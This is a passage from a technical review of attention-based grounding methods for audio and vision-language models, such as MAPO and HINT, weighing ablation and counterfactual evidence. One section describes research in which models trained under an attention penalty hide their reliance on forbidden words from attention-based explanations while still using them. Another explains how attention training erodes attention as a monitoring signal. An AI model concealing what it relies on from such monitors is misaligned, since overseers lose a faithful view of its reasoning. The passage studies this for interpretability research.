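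For random MMSU questions under silence, the lead is 68.0 − 60.0 = 8.0 and the shortfall is 37.5 − 36.0 = 1.5, which gives 9.5. So 8 of the 9.5 points come from MAPO's higher accuracy on clean audio. The same split for every set and alteration is:

| Questions | Lead with real recording | $D$, silence | $D$, mismatched | $D$, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU, random | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 |
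| MMAU, audio-essential | 7.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| MMSU, random | 8.0 | 9.5 | 7.0 | 9.5 |
| MMSU, audio-essential | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 |

Averaged over all twelve, MAPO's lead with the recording accounts for about two thirds of the difference. This lead is some evidence that MAPO extracts more information from the audio, because it disappears when silence replaces the recording. But it would also disappear if both models extracted the same information and MAPO only reasoned better about it, since silence leaves nothing to reason about. MAPO's shortfall on silence is also ambiguous, because MAPO may rely less on its language prior or may just guess worse.

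Another problem is that the audio-essential sets were defined by the wrong answers of the base model that both models were trained from. The model whose text-only guesses changed less in training will repeat more of those wrong answers. That alone could produce MAPO's 12% against GRPO's 20%, and the differences on these sets are indeed largest in the text-only condition.

Xiao and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the differences. As a rough guide, if exactly one of the two models were right on a fifth of the questions in each condition, the 95% intervals would extend about 9 points either way, and only five of the twelve would exclude zero. All twelve differences are positive, but this is weaker evidence than twelve independent positive differences would be, because the three in each row share the same clean scores.

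On unaltered audio, MAPO scored 68.0% on a random sample of 200 MMSU questions but 79.35% on the full benchmark. That gap is about four standard errors, so the altered-audio test probably used different settings, such as a tighter limit on response length. If so, MAPO's 8-point lead could partly reflect how well each model performs under those settings. After the first training stage, its lead on the full benchmark was only 0.7 points.

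The test also left out the mask-only model, so its result can't be credited to the attention loss rather than the mask.

### Removing part of a recording

The local masking test includes the mask-only model. Xiao and colleagues added up the attention each part of a recording received while the model generated its response. They then removed a fixed share of the recording, choosing the most-attended parts, the least-attended parts, or random parts of the same total length. Their selectivity score is the accuracy after random removal minus the accuracy after removing the most-attended parts. A positive score means the model attends most to parts that matter more for its answer than random parts do.

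These are the results in percentage points. The last two columns use the least-attended parts for comparison instead of random ones:

| Share removed | Selectivity, mask only | Selectivity, full MAPO | Least minus most, mask only | Least minus most, full MAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 | 1.8 | −2.5 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 4.2 | 4.6 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 4.6 | 4.2 | 10.2 | 4.8 |
| 50% | 4.6 | 6.8 | 7.6 | 13.9 |

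Selectivity is positive throughout, so in both models the most-attended audio contains more useful evidence than a random stretch. The difference between the models is much less clear. Full MAPO's selectivity is 0.4 points higher with 10% of the recording removed, 0.4 lower with 30% removed, and 2.2 higher with 50% removed. When the baseline is the least-attended parts instead of random ones, Full MAPO is 5.4 points lower at 30%.

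These gaps are probably within the noise. Most of the reported accuracies are consistent with samples of 118 questions for the mask-only model and 123 for full MAPO, so one question changes accuracy by about 0.8 points. The mask-only model's accuracy also rose from 79.7% with the least-attended 5% removed to 87.3% with the least-attended 30% removed. Removing distracting sounds could help a little, but a rise of 7.6 points looks more like chance.

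Full MAPO was generally more accurate than the mask-only model when random or little-attended parts of the input were removed. This fits its better benchmark scores, but it isn't evidence that its attention is better placed. The test also doesn't separate the effect of the caption from that of the answer comparison.

### Blank images

An equivalent test on images gave a far more dramatic result. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Deltas*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO and with DAPO. They then tested both models on six benchmarks, mostly mathematics, with the real images, with plain black or white ones, and with text only. These are the average accuracies (%):

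| Training | Real image | Blank image | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.0 | 59.8 | 58.3 |
| DAPO | 55.8 | 55.4 | 56.3 |

Other measurements by Gao and colleagues make it hard to believe their conclusion that reinforcement learning had turned the models into "blind reasoners" that exploit shortcuts in the text. On MathVista, hiding random patches of the image cut the model's accuracy before reinforcement learning from 55.9% to 32.4%, yet the GRPO model supposedly scored 64.8% with a blank image.

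Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) got a very different result from the same base model in *Same Reward, Different Skills*. They trained it with GRPO on a mixture in which two thirds of the questions came from ViRL39K, the dataset that Gao and colleagues used. Their model scored 69.6% on MathVista with images and 36.7% without. It trained for only 30 steps, but a longer run would have to make the model much better at guessing answers without images to close that gap.

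One example in *Thinking with Deltas* suggests what went wrong with the blind scores. The question asks how many items in a bar chart sold fewer than five units in at least one store. The text-only response names the items and gives bar heights, which Gao and colleagues label as hallucinated, but these match the response written with the chart. A model can't guess these details. It may have memorised the question or been given the image by mistake. The numbers may also have been added when Gao and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro shorten the responses for publication. Without a replication, the blind scores are weak evidence that reinforcement learning makes models ignore images.

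Gao and colleagues also propose a remedy, a training objective that pushes the model's predictions apart when patches of the image are missing and pulls them together when the image is only noisy. It raised GRPO's average from 62.0% to 65.2%. They did not repeat the blind test on the improved model, so the gain doesn't show that the model became less able to answer without the image.

### Counterfactual pairs

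Silence and blank images are limited as tests because they remove the evidence for the correct answer without making another answer correct. A mismatched recording is no better, because a model that relies heavily on the audio should then get the question wrong. Ye and colleagues instead change the evidence so that a different answer becomes correct.

In one of their scenes, eight labelled points lie on a grid, and the question asks for the $x$-coordinate of the lowest point. That point, K8, is at (−1, −1), so the answer is −1. The second image moves K8 to (6, −1) and leaves everything else alone, so the answer to the same question is 6. A pair counts as solved only if the model answers both correctly. If $C_{j,a}$ and $C_{j,b}$ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score over $N$ pairs is

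$$\text{PairAcc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} C_{j,a}\,C_{j,b}$$

A model that ignores the image and always picks its most likely answer gives the same answer to both images. That answer is right for at most one of them, so every product is zero. This removes the credit for guessing that complicates the audio test. An audio version might keep the wagon question and its options but replace the hoofbeats with the click of rail joints.

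Ye and colleagues used such pairs to test what ordinary training improves. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, for 100 steps with the vision encoder frozen. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 17.5% to 41.3%. On pairs where an arrow marks the point and the model only has to read its value, accuracy rose by 14.3 percentage points, compared with 1.8 points on pairs where the question names the point and the model has to find it. The smaller gain was statistically equivalent to zero by a margin set in advance.

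Longer training made the model worse at finding points. Ye and colleagues call this grounding corrosion. They trained the 3-billion-parameter model twice for 400 steps, with real images and a trainable vision encoder:

| Step | Geometry3K, run 1 (%) | Finding a point, run 1 (%) | Geometry3K, run 2 (%) | Finding a point, run 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.5 | 45.5 | 17.5 | 45.5 |
| 100 | 43.1 | 47.7 | 42.8 | 46.5 |
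| 200 | 48.3 | 45.0 | 49.6 | 44.7 |
| 400 | 43.6 | 40.7 | 45.3 | 41.3 |

By the end of training, both runs were worse than the untrained model at finding a named point, by 4.8 and 4.2 points, and the intervals for both differences exclude zero. The benchmark score alone would not have shown this decline, since it was still two and a half times its starting value.

However, the two skills diverged mainly between steps 100 and 200. After step 200 the benchmark score fell too, by 4.7 and 4.3 points, so the later loss looks more like general overtraining than a trade of vision for reasoning. Ye and colleagues point out that these runs differ from the shorter ones in several ways, including the trainable encoder, so the cause is uncertain. A 7-billion-parameter model with a frozen encoder scored 3.5 points higher on point-finding after 100 steps.

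### Training without the source

Removing an image at test time shows whether a model's answers depend on it, but not whether the model learned anything from images during training. To test this, Ye and colleagues replaced every training image with a plain grey one and tested the models with real images. On Geometry3K, the 7-billion-parameter model still achieved 78% of the gain from ordinary training (95% interval 64% to 92%), and the smaller model achieved 52%.

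The untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 23.5% on Geometry3K with real images and 8.0% with grey ones, a drop of 15.5 points. After training on grey images alone, it scored 42.8% and 13.1%, a drop of 29.6. The difference between the drops is 14.1 points, almost as large as the biggest one for MAPO, even though the training contained no visual information. The model had presumably become better at solving geometry problems, which helps more when the diagram is visible. A positive $D_c$ in the altered-audio test therefore doesn't show that training taught the MAPO model to use the audio. Training models with GRPO and MAPO on silent recordings and testing them on real ones would help to settle this.

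Blind training fails when the questions can't be answered without the image. Ye and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model on scenes like the one with K8, using ordinary GRPO and rewarding only correct answers and format. On new scenes with 20 points, more than any in training, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 74.0% after 30 steps and 87.5% after 100. After 30 steps of blind training on grey images, it was 38.5%. The gap between real and grey training averaged 35.4 points over four seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.9.

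The grey-image model had little chance to learn, though, because it almost never received the reward for a correct answer. In a more informative version, Ye and colleagues kept the real images but added a caption to each prompt, written by a larger model that hadn't seen the question. The captions often contained the answer. The model trained with captions received nearly the full reward, as it had without them, but when tested on images alone it improved by only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 for the same seeds without captions.

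A reasoning model's description of its source could act as the same kind of shortcut. Ye and colleagues suggest choosing training questions that make the source necessary, including audio questions about distinctions that a transcript omits. On their constructed scenes, this worked without token weights or an attention loss. Training only on these scenes lowered accuracy on ordinary ViRL39K questions from 50.9% to 41.9%. A training mixture that was one-third constructed scenes avoided that drop and kept over 80% of the gain.

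## When a model attends to the source but does not use it

An attention loss trains a model's attention weights, while tests with altered recordings and images check its answers. A model can attend to the source without using the information in it, or use that information while hardly attending to the source.

### From attention to an answer

A head adds the value vectors it reads to a running vector for the current token. Other heads and later layers also add to this vector before the model turns it into probabilities.

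Suppose the model is choosing between "Horse-drawn wagon" and "Train". If the contributions simply add up, the lead of "Horse-drawn wagon" in the output scores is

$$\Delta = \sum_{j \in S} \alpha_j c_j + \sum_{j \notin S} \alpha_j c_j + r$$

where $c_j$ is how strongly the value vector at position $j$ favours the wagon per unit of attention, and $r$ is everything the rest of the network adds. Let $c_j$ be 2 for every audio token and −3 for every text token, because the caption mentions rail joints, and let $r$ be 0. With an attention mass of 0.025 on the audio, $\Delta$ is about −2.9. Raising the mass to 0.36, as MAPO's attention loss did, gives −1.2, so the model still answers "Train". If later layers then add an $r$ of −5, no amount of attention to the audio will change the answer.

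A source can also have a large effect on the output while receiving little attention. If the audio's $c_j$ were 200 instead of 2, an attention mass of 0.025 would contribute 5 points, more than the text contributes.

A later token can also get source information from text tokens that absorbed it earlier, which is why Gupta and colleagues needed their stricter block. The internal vectors behind "clattering" can hold more about the sound than the word does, but when a later token attends to them, attention mass counts this as attention to text.

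### The right region and the wrong answer

In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where a vision-language model attends to the evidence but still answers incorrectly. They used a dataset in which people had marked the part of each image that answers the question, and compared attention to the marked patches with attention to the rest. In the deeper layers, the marked patches received much more attention per token, even when the answer was wrong. In one example, the model connected "logitech" with "nano receiver", which they attributed to the two terms probably appearing together often in training text.

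A model that attends to the source but does not use it has been described as seeing the evidence without believing it. But attention to an image patch doesn't show that the patch's vector contains the detail the question needs. The image encoder may have blurred a small digit, for example, in which case the failure is still one of perception.

Their remedy doesn't settle this either. It uses about 100 marked examples to find the 10% of layers whose attention best matches the evidence. For a new question, it smooths those layers' attention map and uses it to highlight the corresponding region in the image. The model then answers from the highlighted image. This improved accuracy in all the model families tested, without any training, so the attention maps did contain useful information about location. But the highlighting could have either helped the model use evidence it had already perceived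 or made the evidence easier to perceive.

Nor do models always find the evidence, as in Esmaeilkhani and Latecki's line-crossing task.

Strong prior knowledge could override the evidence. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Dang et al., 2025) tested five leading models of the time on familiar images with one detail changed, such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe or a chicken with a third leg. The models had answered every question about the unmodified images correctly. On the altered ones, they averaged 17.05% accuracy, and 75.7% of their answers matched common knowledge. Writing the subject's name on the image, for example "Adidas", lowered counting accuracy by another 2 to 6 points. The name leaves the stripes as visible as before, so the extra errors probably come from the prior. However, the study didn't measure attention, so the models may not have attended closely to the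 stripes.

### A red collar

Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, traced one failure through the layers of PaliGemma, a small model from Google. They showed it a photograph of a dog on a surfboard and asked whether the dog was wearing a collar. The model answered "No" with a probability of 54.6%, although the dog's red collar was clearly visible. Its attention was unusually concentrated, with a single main focus.

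To see how the answer developed, they converted the running vector after each layer into output scores, as if the model had stopped there. "Yes" gained probability over roughly the first ten layers and lost it by layer 14 of 18. This looks like the large negative $r$ in the example above, with later layers overriding a correct reading.

The trace has two weaknesses. Mann and colleagues say that the model attended to the dog, but they don't show that it attended to the collar. They also report a margin of +9.57 at layer 14. By their own definition, a positive margin favours the correct answer, which is hard to reconcile with the suppression of "Yes" at the same layer.

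Their larger result is that the shape of a model's attention hardly predicts whether its answer is right. Across 3,090 questions and three models, they measured how widely attention was spread over the image and how many separate clusters it formed. The correlations with correctness were −0.012 and 0.001, and both confidence intervals include zero. Attention still mattered to the answers, since hiding the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points for LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 for PaliGemma.

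Neither measure accounts for where the evidence is, so these correlations don't show that attending to the right place is useless. A model that focuses on the surfboard gets the same score as one that focuses equally on the collar. The three models also date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Attention maps do contain some information about reliability that simple measures of focus miss. When Mann and colleagues trained a classifier on LLaVA's full attention maps, it predicted correctness with a score of 0.725, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sampling ten answers and checking how often they agreed did a little better, at 0.784.

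### Choosing an option without favouring it

In *Mind's Eye*, Sinha, Kanade and colleagues (2026) tested people and models on a benchmark of visual puzzles, such as mentally folding paper or rotating shapes, with the answer options drawn in the image. People scored about 80% and the best models less than 50%. For 200 puzzles, the researchers also recorded how much attention a model gave to each option while it reasoned.

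Attention to the correct option correlated with success at 0.34, which accounts for about 12% of the variation in correctness. When the model was right, the correct option got an average score of 0.24 and the distractors 0.16. When it was wrong, the scores were 0.18 and 0.17, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

They repeated the analysis with a measure that corrects for heavy attention to positions with no useful content, and the correlation rose to 0.41. When the model answered wrongly, the option it chose did not get significantly more attention than the correct one ($p = 0.31$), so nobody could have predicted from the attention weights alone which of the two it would pick.

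Sinha, Kanade and colleagues conclude that models attend to the right places but cannot reason about what is there. The wrong answers don't support the first claim, because the model did not single out the correct option in those cases. A careful comparison of similar options would also produce equal attention. The sample may be unusual too, since the test statistics imply that the model solved about 44% of the 200 puzzles, while no open model averaged more than 29% on the full benchmark.

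### HINT and the irrelevant regions

If a model can attend to evidence without using it, training it to attend to the right evidence might improve accuracy for some reason other than better use of that evidence. This happened with earlier visual question-answering models.

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, wanted models to rely on the same parts of an image as people do. They used data from an experiment in which people sharpened parts of a blurred image until they could answer a question about it. The resulting maps of the sharpened areas covered about 6% of the training questions. They tested the models on VQA-CP, a benchmark whose common answers differ between training and test. For example, the usual answer to "What sport...?" might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test, so a model that has memorised the usual training answers does badly.

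Training the model's attention to match the human maps left accuracy on this test almost unchanged, at 39.37% compared with 39.49% without it. Selvaraju and colleagues explained that the layers after the attention step could still fail to use what the attention had selected.

Their method, HINT (Human Importance-aware Network Tuning), therefore trains a different quantity. For each image region $r$, it computes how much the score of the correct answer, $o$, would change with the region's features $P^r_i$:

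$$g_r = \sum_i \frac{\partial o}{\partial P^r_i}$$

It then compares regions in pairs. Whenever $g$ ranks a pair differently from the human map, the loss adds the difference between the two values. Because $g$ depends on every layer between the image and the answer, the loss also trains the later layers. Accuracy rose to 46.73%.

They also hid regions one at a time and measured how much the answer's score changed. The ranking of regions by this effect had a correlation of 0.48 with the ranking by gradients, but only 0.10 with the ranking by attention.

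The gain seemed to show that the model had learned to use the right evidence. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, checked this by training models on the wrong evidence. They inverted the human maps, so that the model learned to rely on the regions people had found unimportant. In other runs they gave the regions random importance scores, either fixed or redrawn on every pass through the data. They did the same with SCR (Self-Critical Reasoning), a related method that penalises a model when unimportant regions affect the correct answer more than important ones do. These are the accuracies (%), averaged over five runs:

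| Regions used in training | HINT, VQA-CP test | SCR, VQA-CP test | HINT, VQA-CP training | SCR, VQA-CP training | HINT, VQAv2 | SCR, VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Relevant | 48.2 | 49.1 | 73.9 | 75.9 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 71.2 | 75.7 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
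| Random, redrawn | 48.1 | 49.2 | 71.9 | 69.6 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

On the VQA-CP test, the irrelevant and random regions worked as well as the relevant ones, with no statistically significant differences between them. HINT with relevant regions also agreed with each of the other two versions on 90–92% of questions, meaning that both were right or both were wrong.

Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the methods worked by regularising the models. The extra loss disrupted what the models had learned from the training answers, which helps on a test where those answers mislead. Accuracy on the training questions fell by 8 to 14 points. On VQAv2, where the usual answers are the same in training and testing, every version did worse than the baseline.

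They then left out the visual cues altogether and instead used a loss that pushes the score of every possible answer, right or wrong, towards zero. With this loss applied to a fixed 1% of the training set, the model scored 48.9% on the VQA-CP test.

When HINT and SCR used relevant regions, the region that most influenced a correct answer was one of the three most relevant in 29.8% and 19.8% of cases, respectively. Both figures were higher than with irrelevant or random regions, but the better grounding did not improve test accuracy.

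The control also weakens the original argument for using gradients instead of attention. If random gradients produce the same gain, HINT's 7-point lead over attention training can't show that gradients ground a model better. The occlusion result doesn't depend on that comparison, so the control doesn't weaken it.

### The same control for newer methods

Xiao and colleagues include no comparable control in their experiments with MAPO. They removed random parts of recordings, but only when testing trained models. A training control might reward attention to an arbitrary set of text tokens in the prompt instead of the audio. If benchmark scores still rose, better use of the audio could not be the reason.

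MAPO's attention loss also lowered training accuracy while raising benchmark scores, so its gains might come from the kind of regularisation that helped HINT. But this explanation is less likely for MAPO. That regularisation improved results on a test that reverses the usual answers and worsened them on VQAv2, which doesn't reverse them, whereas MAPO improved on ordinary audio benchmarks.

Yang and colleagues came closer to the control with GRAD. When they used a random rollout as the target instead of the best one, GRAD's accuracy fell below that of plain GRPO. If GRAD worked only by disturbing the model's learned behavior, a random target should have helped too. The comparison is milder than the one with HINT, because even a random rollout attends to the same image to answer the same question. For their control, Deng and colleagues supervised random heads but kept the relevant regions as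 the target.

### Does attention explain a prediction?

Researchers debated whether models use what they attend to before these models existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied text classifiers with one attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which reads a sentence word by word and carries information forward. They reasoned that if attention explains a prediction, the most-attended words should also be the most important by other measures, and changing the attention should change the prediction.

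Attention weights did not consistently agree with gradients. The average rank correlation between them ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset. Very different attention weights could also give almost the same output. For one hostile film review, the model attended mainly to the word "waste". Moving that weight to "was", with the rest of the model unchanged, left the prediction just as negative.

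The correlations rose to between 0.48 and 0.84 in a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention step. In the recurrent network, the vector at one word already contains information from its neighbours, so attention to that word may be using information from another. The same should be true of the deep layers where Xiao and colleagues measure attention mass.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation. They also argued that a fair test must consider the whole model, since the model learns attention weights together with its other parts. They proposed four tests. The first checks whether a model does better with learned attention than with equal weights, and the second measures how much attention varies between training runs. The third trains a whole model to produce different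 attention, and the fourth uses frozen weights from a trained model to check whether an attention pattern is useful. The misleading patterns did badly on this last test, so their existence doesn't prove that ordinary attention is uninformative.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that anyone who wants to know which inputs mattered should use input saliency methods, which estimate each input's importance, for example from gradients. This is sensible advice for multimodal models too, but gradients are less trustworthy as independent evidence once researchers have trained them to match a target, as in HINT.

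### Attention as a target and as a measure

The argument has a more direct bearing on MAPO when the training itself changes attention. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained text models to hide what they relied on. They chose a set of "impermissible" words, such as "she" and "Mr.", and added the penalty

$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log(1 - m_{\text{imp}})$$

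where $m_{\text{imp}}$ is the attention mass on those words and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The quantity inside the logarithm is the attention mass on everything else. If "everything else" is the recording and the impermissible tokens are the text, this has the same form as MAPO's loss.

In one task, the models had to infer a person's gender from a biography, with labels that depended entirely on the pronouns. Without the penalty, a recurrent model put 96.8% of its attention on the pronouns and got every answer right. With a $\lambda$ of 0.1, that share fell to practically zero, but accuracy stayed at 100%. The model must have kept using the pronouns, because accuracy was only 63.3% when the researchers removed them from the data.

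Pruthi and colleagues found several ways the information got through. Recurrent connections carried it to neighbouring words. When the researchers blocked that route, models tended to lengthen the vectors of the impermissible words, which offsets a small attention weight just as the large $c_j$ does in the wagon example. Other workarounds varied between training runs.

Models could not always evade the penalty. In another task, they had to judge the sentiment of a film review followed by an unrelated sentence, and the penalty applied to attention on the whole review. In a simple model that exchanged no information between words, the penalty cut attention to the review from 48.4% to 8.7%, and accuracy fell from 70.7% to 48.4%, about chance.

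By analogy, a model trained with MAPO's loss could attend less to its own caption but still depend on it just as much. It could also satisfy the loss without changing its answer. Some of the models Gupta and colleagues tested attended heavily to a formatting marker they didn't need, and a model like these could move that attention to an audio token with an equally uninformative value vector.

Nobody has shown that MAPO makes a model attend to audio without using it, and its training seems less likely to cause this. Pruthi and colleagues penalised attention to words that the models needed, so the penalty conflicted with accuracy. In MAPO, using the audio often helps the model earn the accuracy reward. Removing the most-attended parts of a recording also hurt full MAPO's performance more than removing random parts, which would be surprising if the extra attention had no effect on the model's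 answers.

Even so, high attention is weaker evidence of grounding after such training, which matters to anyone who uses attention to monitor a model. As an invented example, suppose half of a model's responses are grounded in the recording, and attention is high in 80% of the grounded responses and 30% of the others. A response with high attention then has a 73% chance of being grounded. If training raises those shares to 95% and 85%, the chance falls to 53%, barely above the 50% chance for any response. The loss may also increase the share of grounded responses, which this example holds fixed. But attention is useful for monitoring only if it differs between grounded and ungrounded responses, and a loss that raises attention in all responses tends to shrink that difference.

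Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their loss directly optimises attention mass, and say this is why they also tested behaviour with altered recordings. Such tests are the right kind of evidence, though the results were ambiguous.

Xiao and colleagues also concede that these tests don't establish that each step of the reasoning is faithful to the audio. When full MAPO wrote that the wagon recording contained hoof-like sounds, it may have detected them at that point, or it may have chosen the answer first and then described sounds to fit. They say a direct test would have to change the recording at individual steps, and they leave this to future work. One such test would swap in a recording of a train after the model finishes its caption and check whether its comparison of the options changes.

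## Failure in models that reason briefly or cannot perceive the evidence

MAPO's mask and attention loss both act on the words of a response, so the response must contain enough words for them to act on. Xiao and colleagues tested this by applying the same training to Qwen3-Omni-Instruct, the version of their model that answers briefly.

Training went well as measured by the reward, with accuracy on the training questions rising to 0.8336 under GRPO and 0.8418 under MAPO. But under GRPO the average reasoning shrank from 62.6 words at the start to 1.75 at step 996, and none of the tracked final responses had more than three words of reasoning. MAPO kept the reasoning at 53.7 words, yet accuracy on MMAU went from 76.5% to 75.9%. That difference is six answers out of 1,000, which could easily be chance.

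### From a rooster to "sheep"

At first, the model described crowing and clucking, ruled out a parrot, a horse and a duck, and answered that a rooster was crowing. Later in GRPO training, its reasoning began with the answer, "chicken", and continued with circular filler such as "chicken call pattern matching within time window confirms existence". By step 996, its reasoning and its answer were both just "sheep".

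The reward permits one-word reasoning. One part checks the answer, and another checks that the reasoning and the answer sit between the right markers, a test that a single word of reasoning can pass. MAPO's usual reward also has a consistency check, but its instructions are to reject a response only if the reasoning contradicts the answer or breaks off early, so the reasoning "Sheep" followed by the answer "sheep" would probably pass.

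It is less obvious why the reasoning shrank, since the reward doesn't charge for length. Xiao and colleagues point to the model's existing preference for short answers and the lower risk of formatting errors. GRPO's factor of $1/T$ may also contribute. In a correct response of 10 tokens, each token gets eight times the push it would get in one of 80. (In wrong responses, the same factor shields the long ones.)

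Reasoning can also shrink in models that start out verbose. In the *Step-Audio-R1 Technical Report* (2025), an audio model trained without a format reward shortened its reasoning from about 3,000 tokens to under 1,500 by iteration 60, and adding the reward prevented this. The Instruct model collapsed even with a format reward.

Xiao and colleagues show that the model stopped writing out its reasoning. They describe this as a collapse in which the model abandons the acoustic evidence, but a model can recognise a bleat and answer "sheep" without explaining itself. They did not test these models on silent or mismatched recordings.

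### Why MAPO had little to work with

Xiao and colleagues attribute MAPO's failure to the lack of descriptive words. Once a response opens with "chicken", a text-only model can predict most of the justification, so the source-dependence scores are close to zero and the mask is nearly uniform. Suppose one token in an 80-token response scores 1.39, the entropy of four equally likely options, and the rest score zero. MAPO's mask gives that token 1.7% of the total weight, compared with 1.25% under GRPO.

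They add that the attention loss lacks valid targets, and that MAPO's extra term shrinks to about 0.00004. Flat scores can't fully explain this shrinkage, because they make every inverse relevance weight equal to 1, which leaves the attention loss at its normal strength. Having few words pass the filter doesn't shrink the loss either, because it is averaged over only those words. With one wrong rollout in eight and an attention mass of 0.025, the term would be about 0.04, a thousand times larger.

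One possible cause is that a model that hardly reasons gives the same answer in all eight rollouts, so every advantage is zero. Another is that attention to the audio is already high in short responses, so the model had no late-stage collapse to correct. If the constant $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the penalty disappears at an attention mass of 0.9.

### Rewarding the content of the reasoning

The Instruct model can learn to reason if the reward pays for it. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Audio-DeepThinker*, started from the same model and compared several rewards. The reasoning score here is a separate grade for the logic and completeness of the written reasoning:

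| Reward | MMAR accuracy (%) | Reasoning score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 70.10 | – |
| Answer and format | 70.50 | 49.17 |
| The above, plus consistency and a reward for thinking | 71.70 | 57.44 |
| Answer and format, plus consistency and similarity to reference reasoning | 73.10 | 64.33 |

For the similarity reward, a language model wrote reference reasoning from the question, the correct answer and a machine-generated caption of the recording. Correct responses received a higher reward the closer their reasoning was to this reference. A second stage on harder recordings raised accuracy to 74.00%. The same two stages raised Qwen3-Omni-Thinking, which already reasons at length, only to 70.00%. So Xiao and colleagues are right that MAPO can't create reasoning, but a method that does create it can start from a model that reasons briefly and still do well.

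The graders in this setup never receive the recording, so they reward agreement with a caption even when the caption is wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave the recording to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote criteria for each question and checked the responses against them. Their 7-billion-parameter model beat the best model of similar size by 4.3 points on MMSU's perception questions.

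### When the distinction is missing

Long, well-supervised reasoning still fails if the model misperceives the sound. *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026) cites benchmark analyses in which perceptual errors, rather than reasoning errors, cause most audio model failures. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that more attention to a recording can't help a model recognize a sound it never learned to distinguish, such as that of a rare instrument.

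In the most extreme case, the encoder maps a wagon and a train to identical vectors, and no attention loss can separate them. Perhaps more often, the vectors differ but the model has not learned what the difference means. Training could fix that if the reward depends on the difference.

### Why outcome rewards train perception weakly

*On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces two tasks for scoring perception and reasoning separately. In one, the model sees a drawing of a graph and must colour its nodes with as few colours as possible so that no two connected nodes share a colour. The other is a Sudoku with handwritten digits. The model first transcribes the connections or the grid, then solves the problem. To test reasoning alone, the researchers replace the model's transcription with the correct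 one.

Reinforcement learning improved reasoning more than perception for both models on both tasks. The reward for a correct solution correlated at 0.65 to 1.00 with correct reasoning but only 0.34 to 0.43 with correct transcription. Wu, Lin and colleagues explain that a correct transcription receives no reward when the reasoning after it fails.

But good reasoning also earns no reward after a misreading. The tasks add two asymmetries between perception and reasoning. First, a colouring can be valid even if the model missed a connection, so the model is sometimes rewarded despite a wrong transcription. Second, the researchers judged the reasoning for these correlations against the model's own transcription, so misreading a Sudoku also counts as a reasoning error if the misread puzzle has no solution. The measure may therefore account for part of the gap.

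They also tried giving the transcription more weight, as a strong relevance mask would. With ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen3-VL-2B transcribed 22.6% of the graphs correctly. The transcription made up about 2% of the tokens. Raising its share of the weight to 10% lowered this accuracy to 15.4%, and raising it to 50% lowered it to 2.2%. MAPO's mask is much weaker, so it may not do similar damage. Extra weight helps when the training signal is correct. In supervised fine-tuning, where the training data contain the correct transcription, giving it extra weight raised the share of problems solved by 10.0 to 13.8 points.

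The alternative is to reward perception directly:

$$R = \alpha\, a_p + (1-\alpha)\, a$$

where $a_p$ is 1 for a correct transcription, $a$ is 1 for a correct solution, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. An oracle reward uses the true transcription. A teacher reward compares the model's transcription with one by Gemini 3 Flash. For a self-given reward, the model tries to solve the problem from its own transcription without the image. With $\alpha = 0.5$, Qwen3-VL-2B got these results on the graphs:

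| Perception reward | Correlation with correct transcription | Transcribed correctly (%) | Solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (solution reward only) | 0.35 | 22.6 | 18.8 |
| Self-given, one attempt | 0.32 | 21.8 | 18.4 |
| Teacher | 0.96 | 25.0 | 21.0 |
| Oracle | 1.00 | 25.4 | 22.4 |

The self-given reward is no better than the ordinary one because a correct transcription still counts as a failure whenever the second attempt at reasoning fails. Averaging four attempts raises the correlation to 0.66 but takes more computation, and the researchers did not train with that version.

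The gains are modest. The teacher's 2.2-point gain is 11 problems out of 500, in a single run. With the best setting for each model and task, the oracle reward raised the share of problems solved by 2.0 to 6.0 points in three of four cases and lowered it by 1.6 points in the fourth. On ordinary benchmarks, a teacher reward added 1.3 points on MathVerse, 0.9 on MMMU-Pro and nothing on HallusionBench.

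### A decoder trained on text

*Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* offers a more general account of why a model can receive a distinction and not use it. A language model learns to interpret vectors that come from text. Vectors from audio also vary in directions that text rarely does, and the model treats this variation as noise. For a property $S$ of the recording, such as the speaker's emotion, the gap is

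$$\Delta = I(Z; S) - \mathrm{GMI}(S)$$

$I(Z;S)$ is the information about $S$ in the vectors $Z$. The generalised mutual information (GMI) is the most information about $S$ that a decoder with fixed weights can extract from $Z$.

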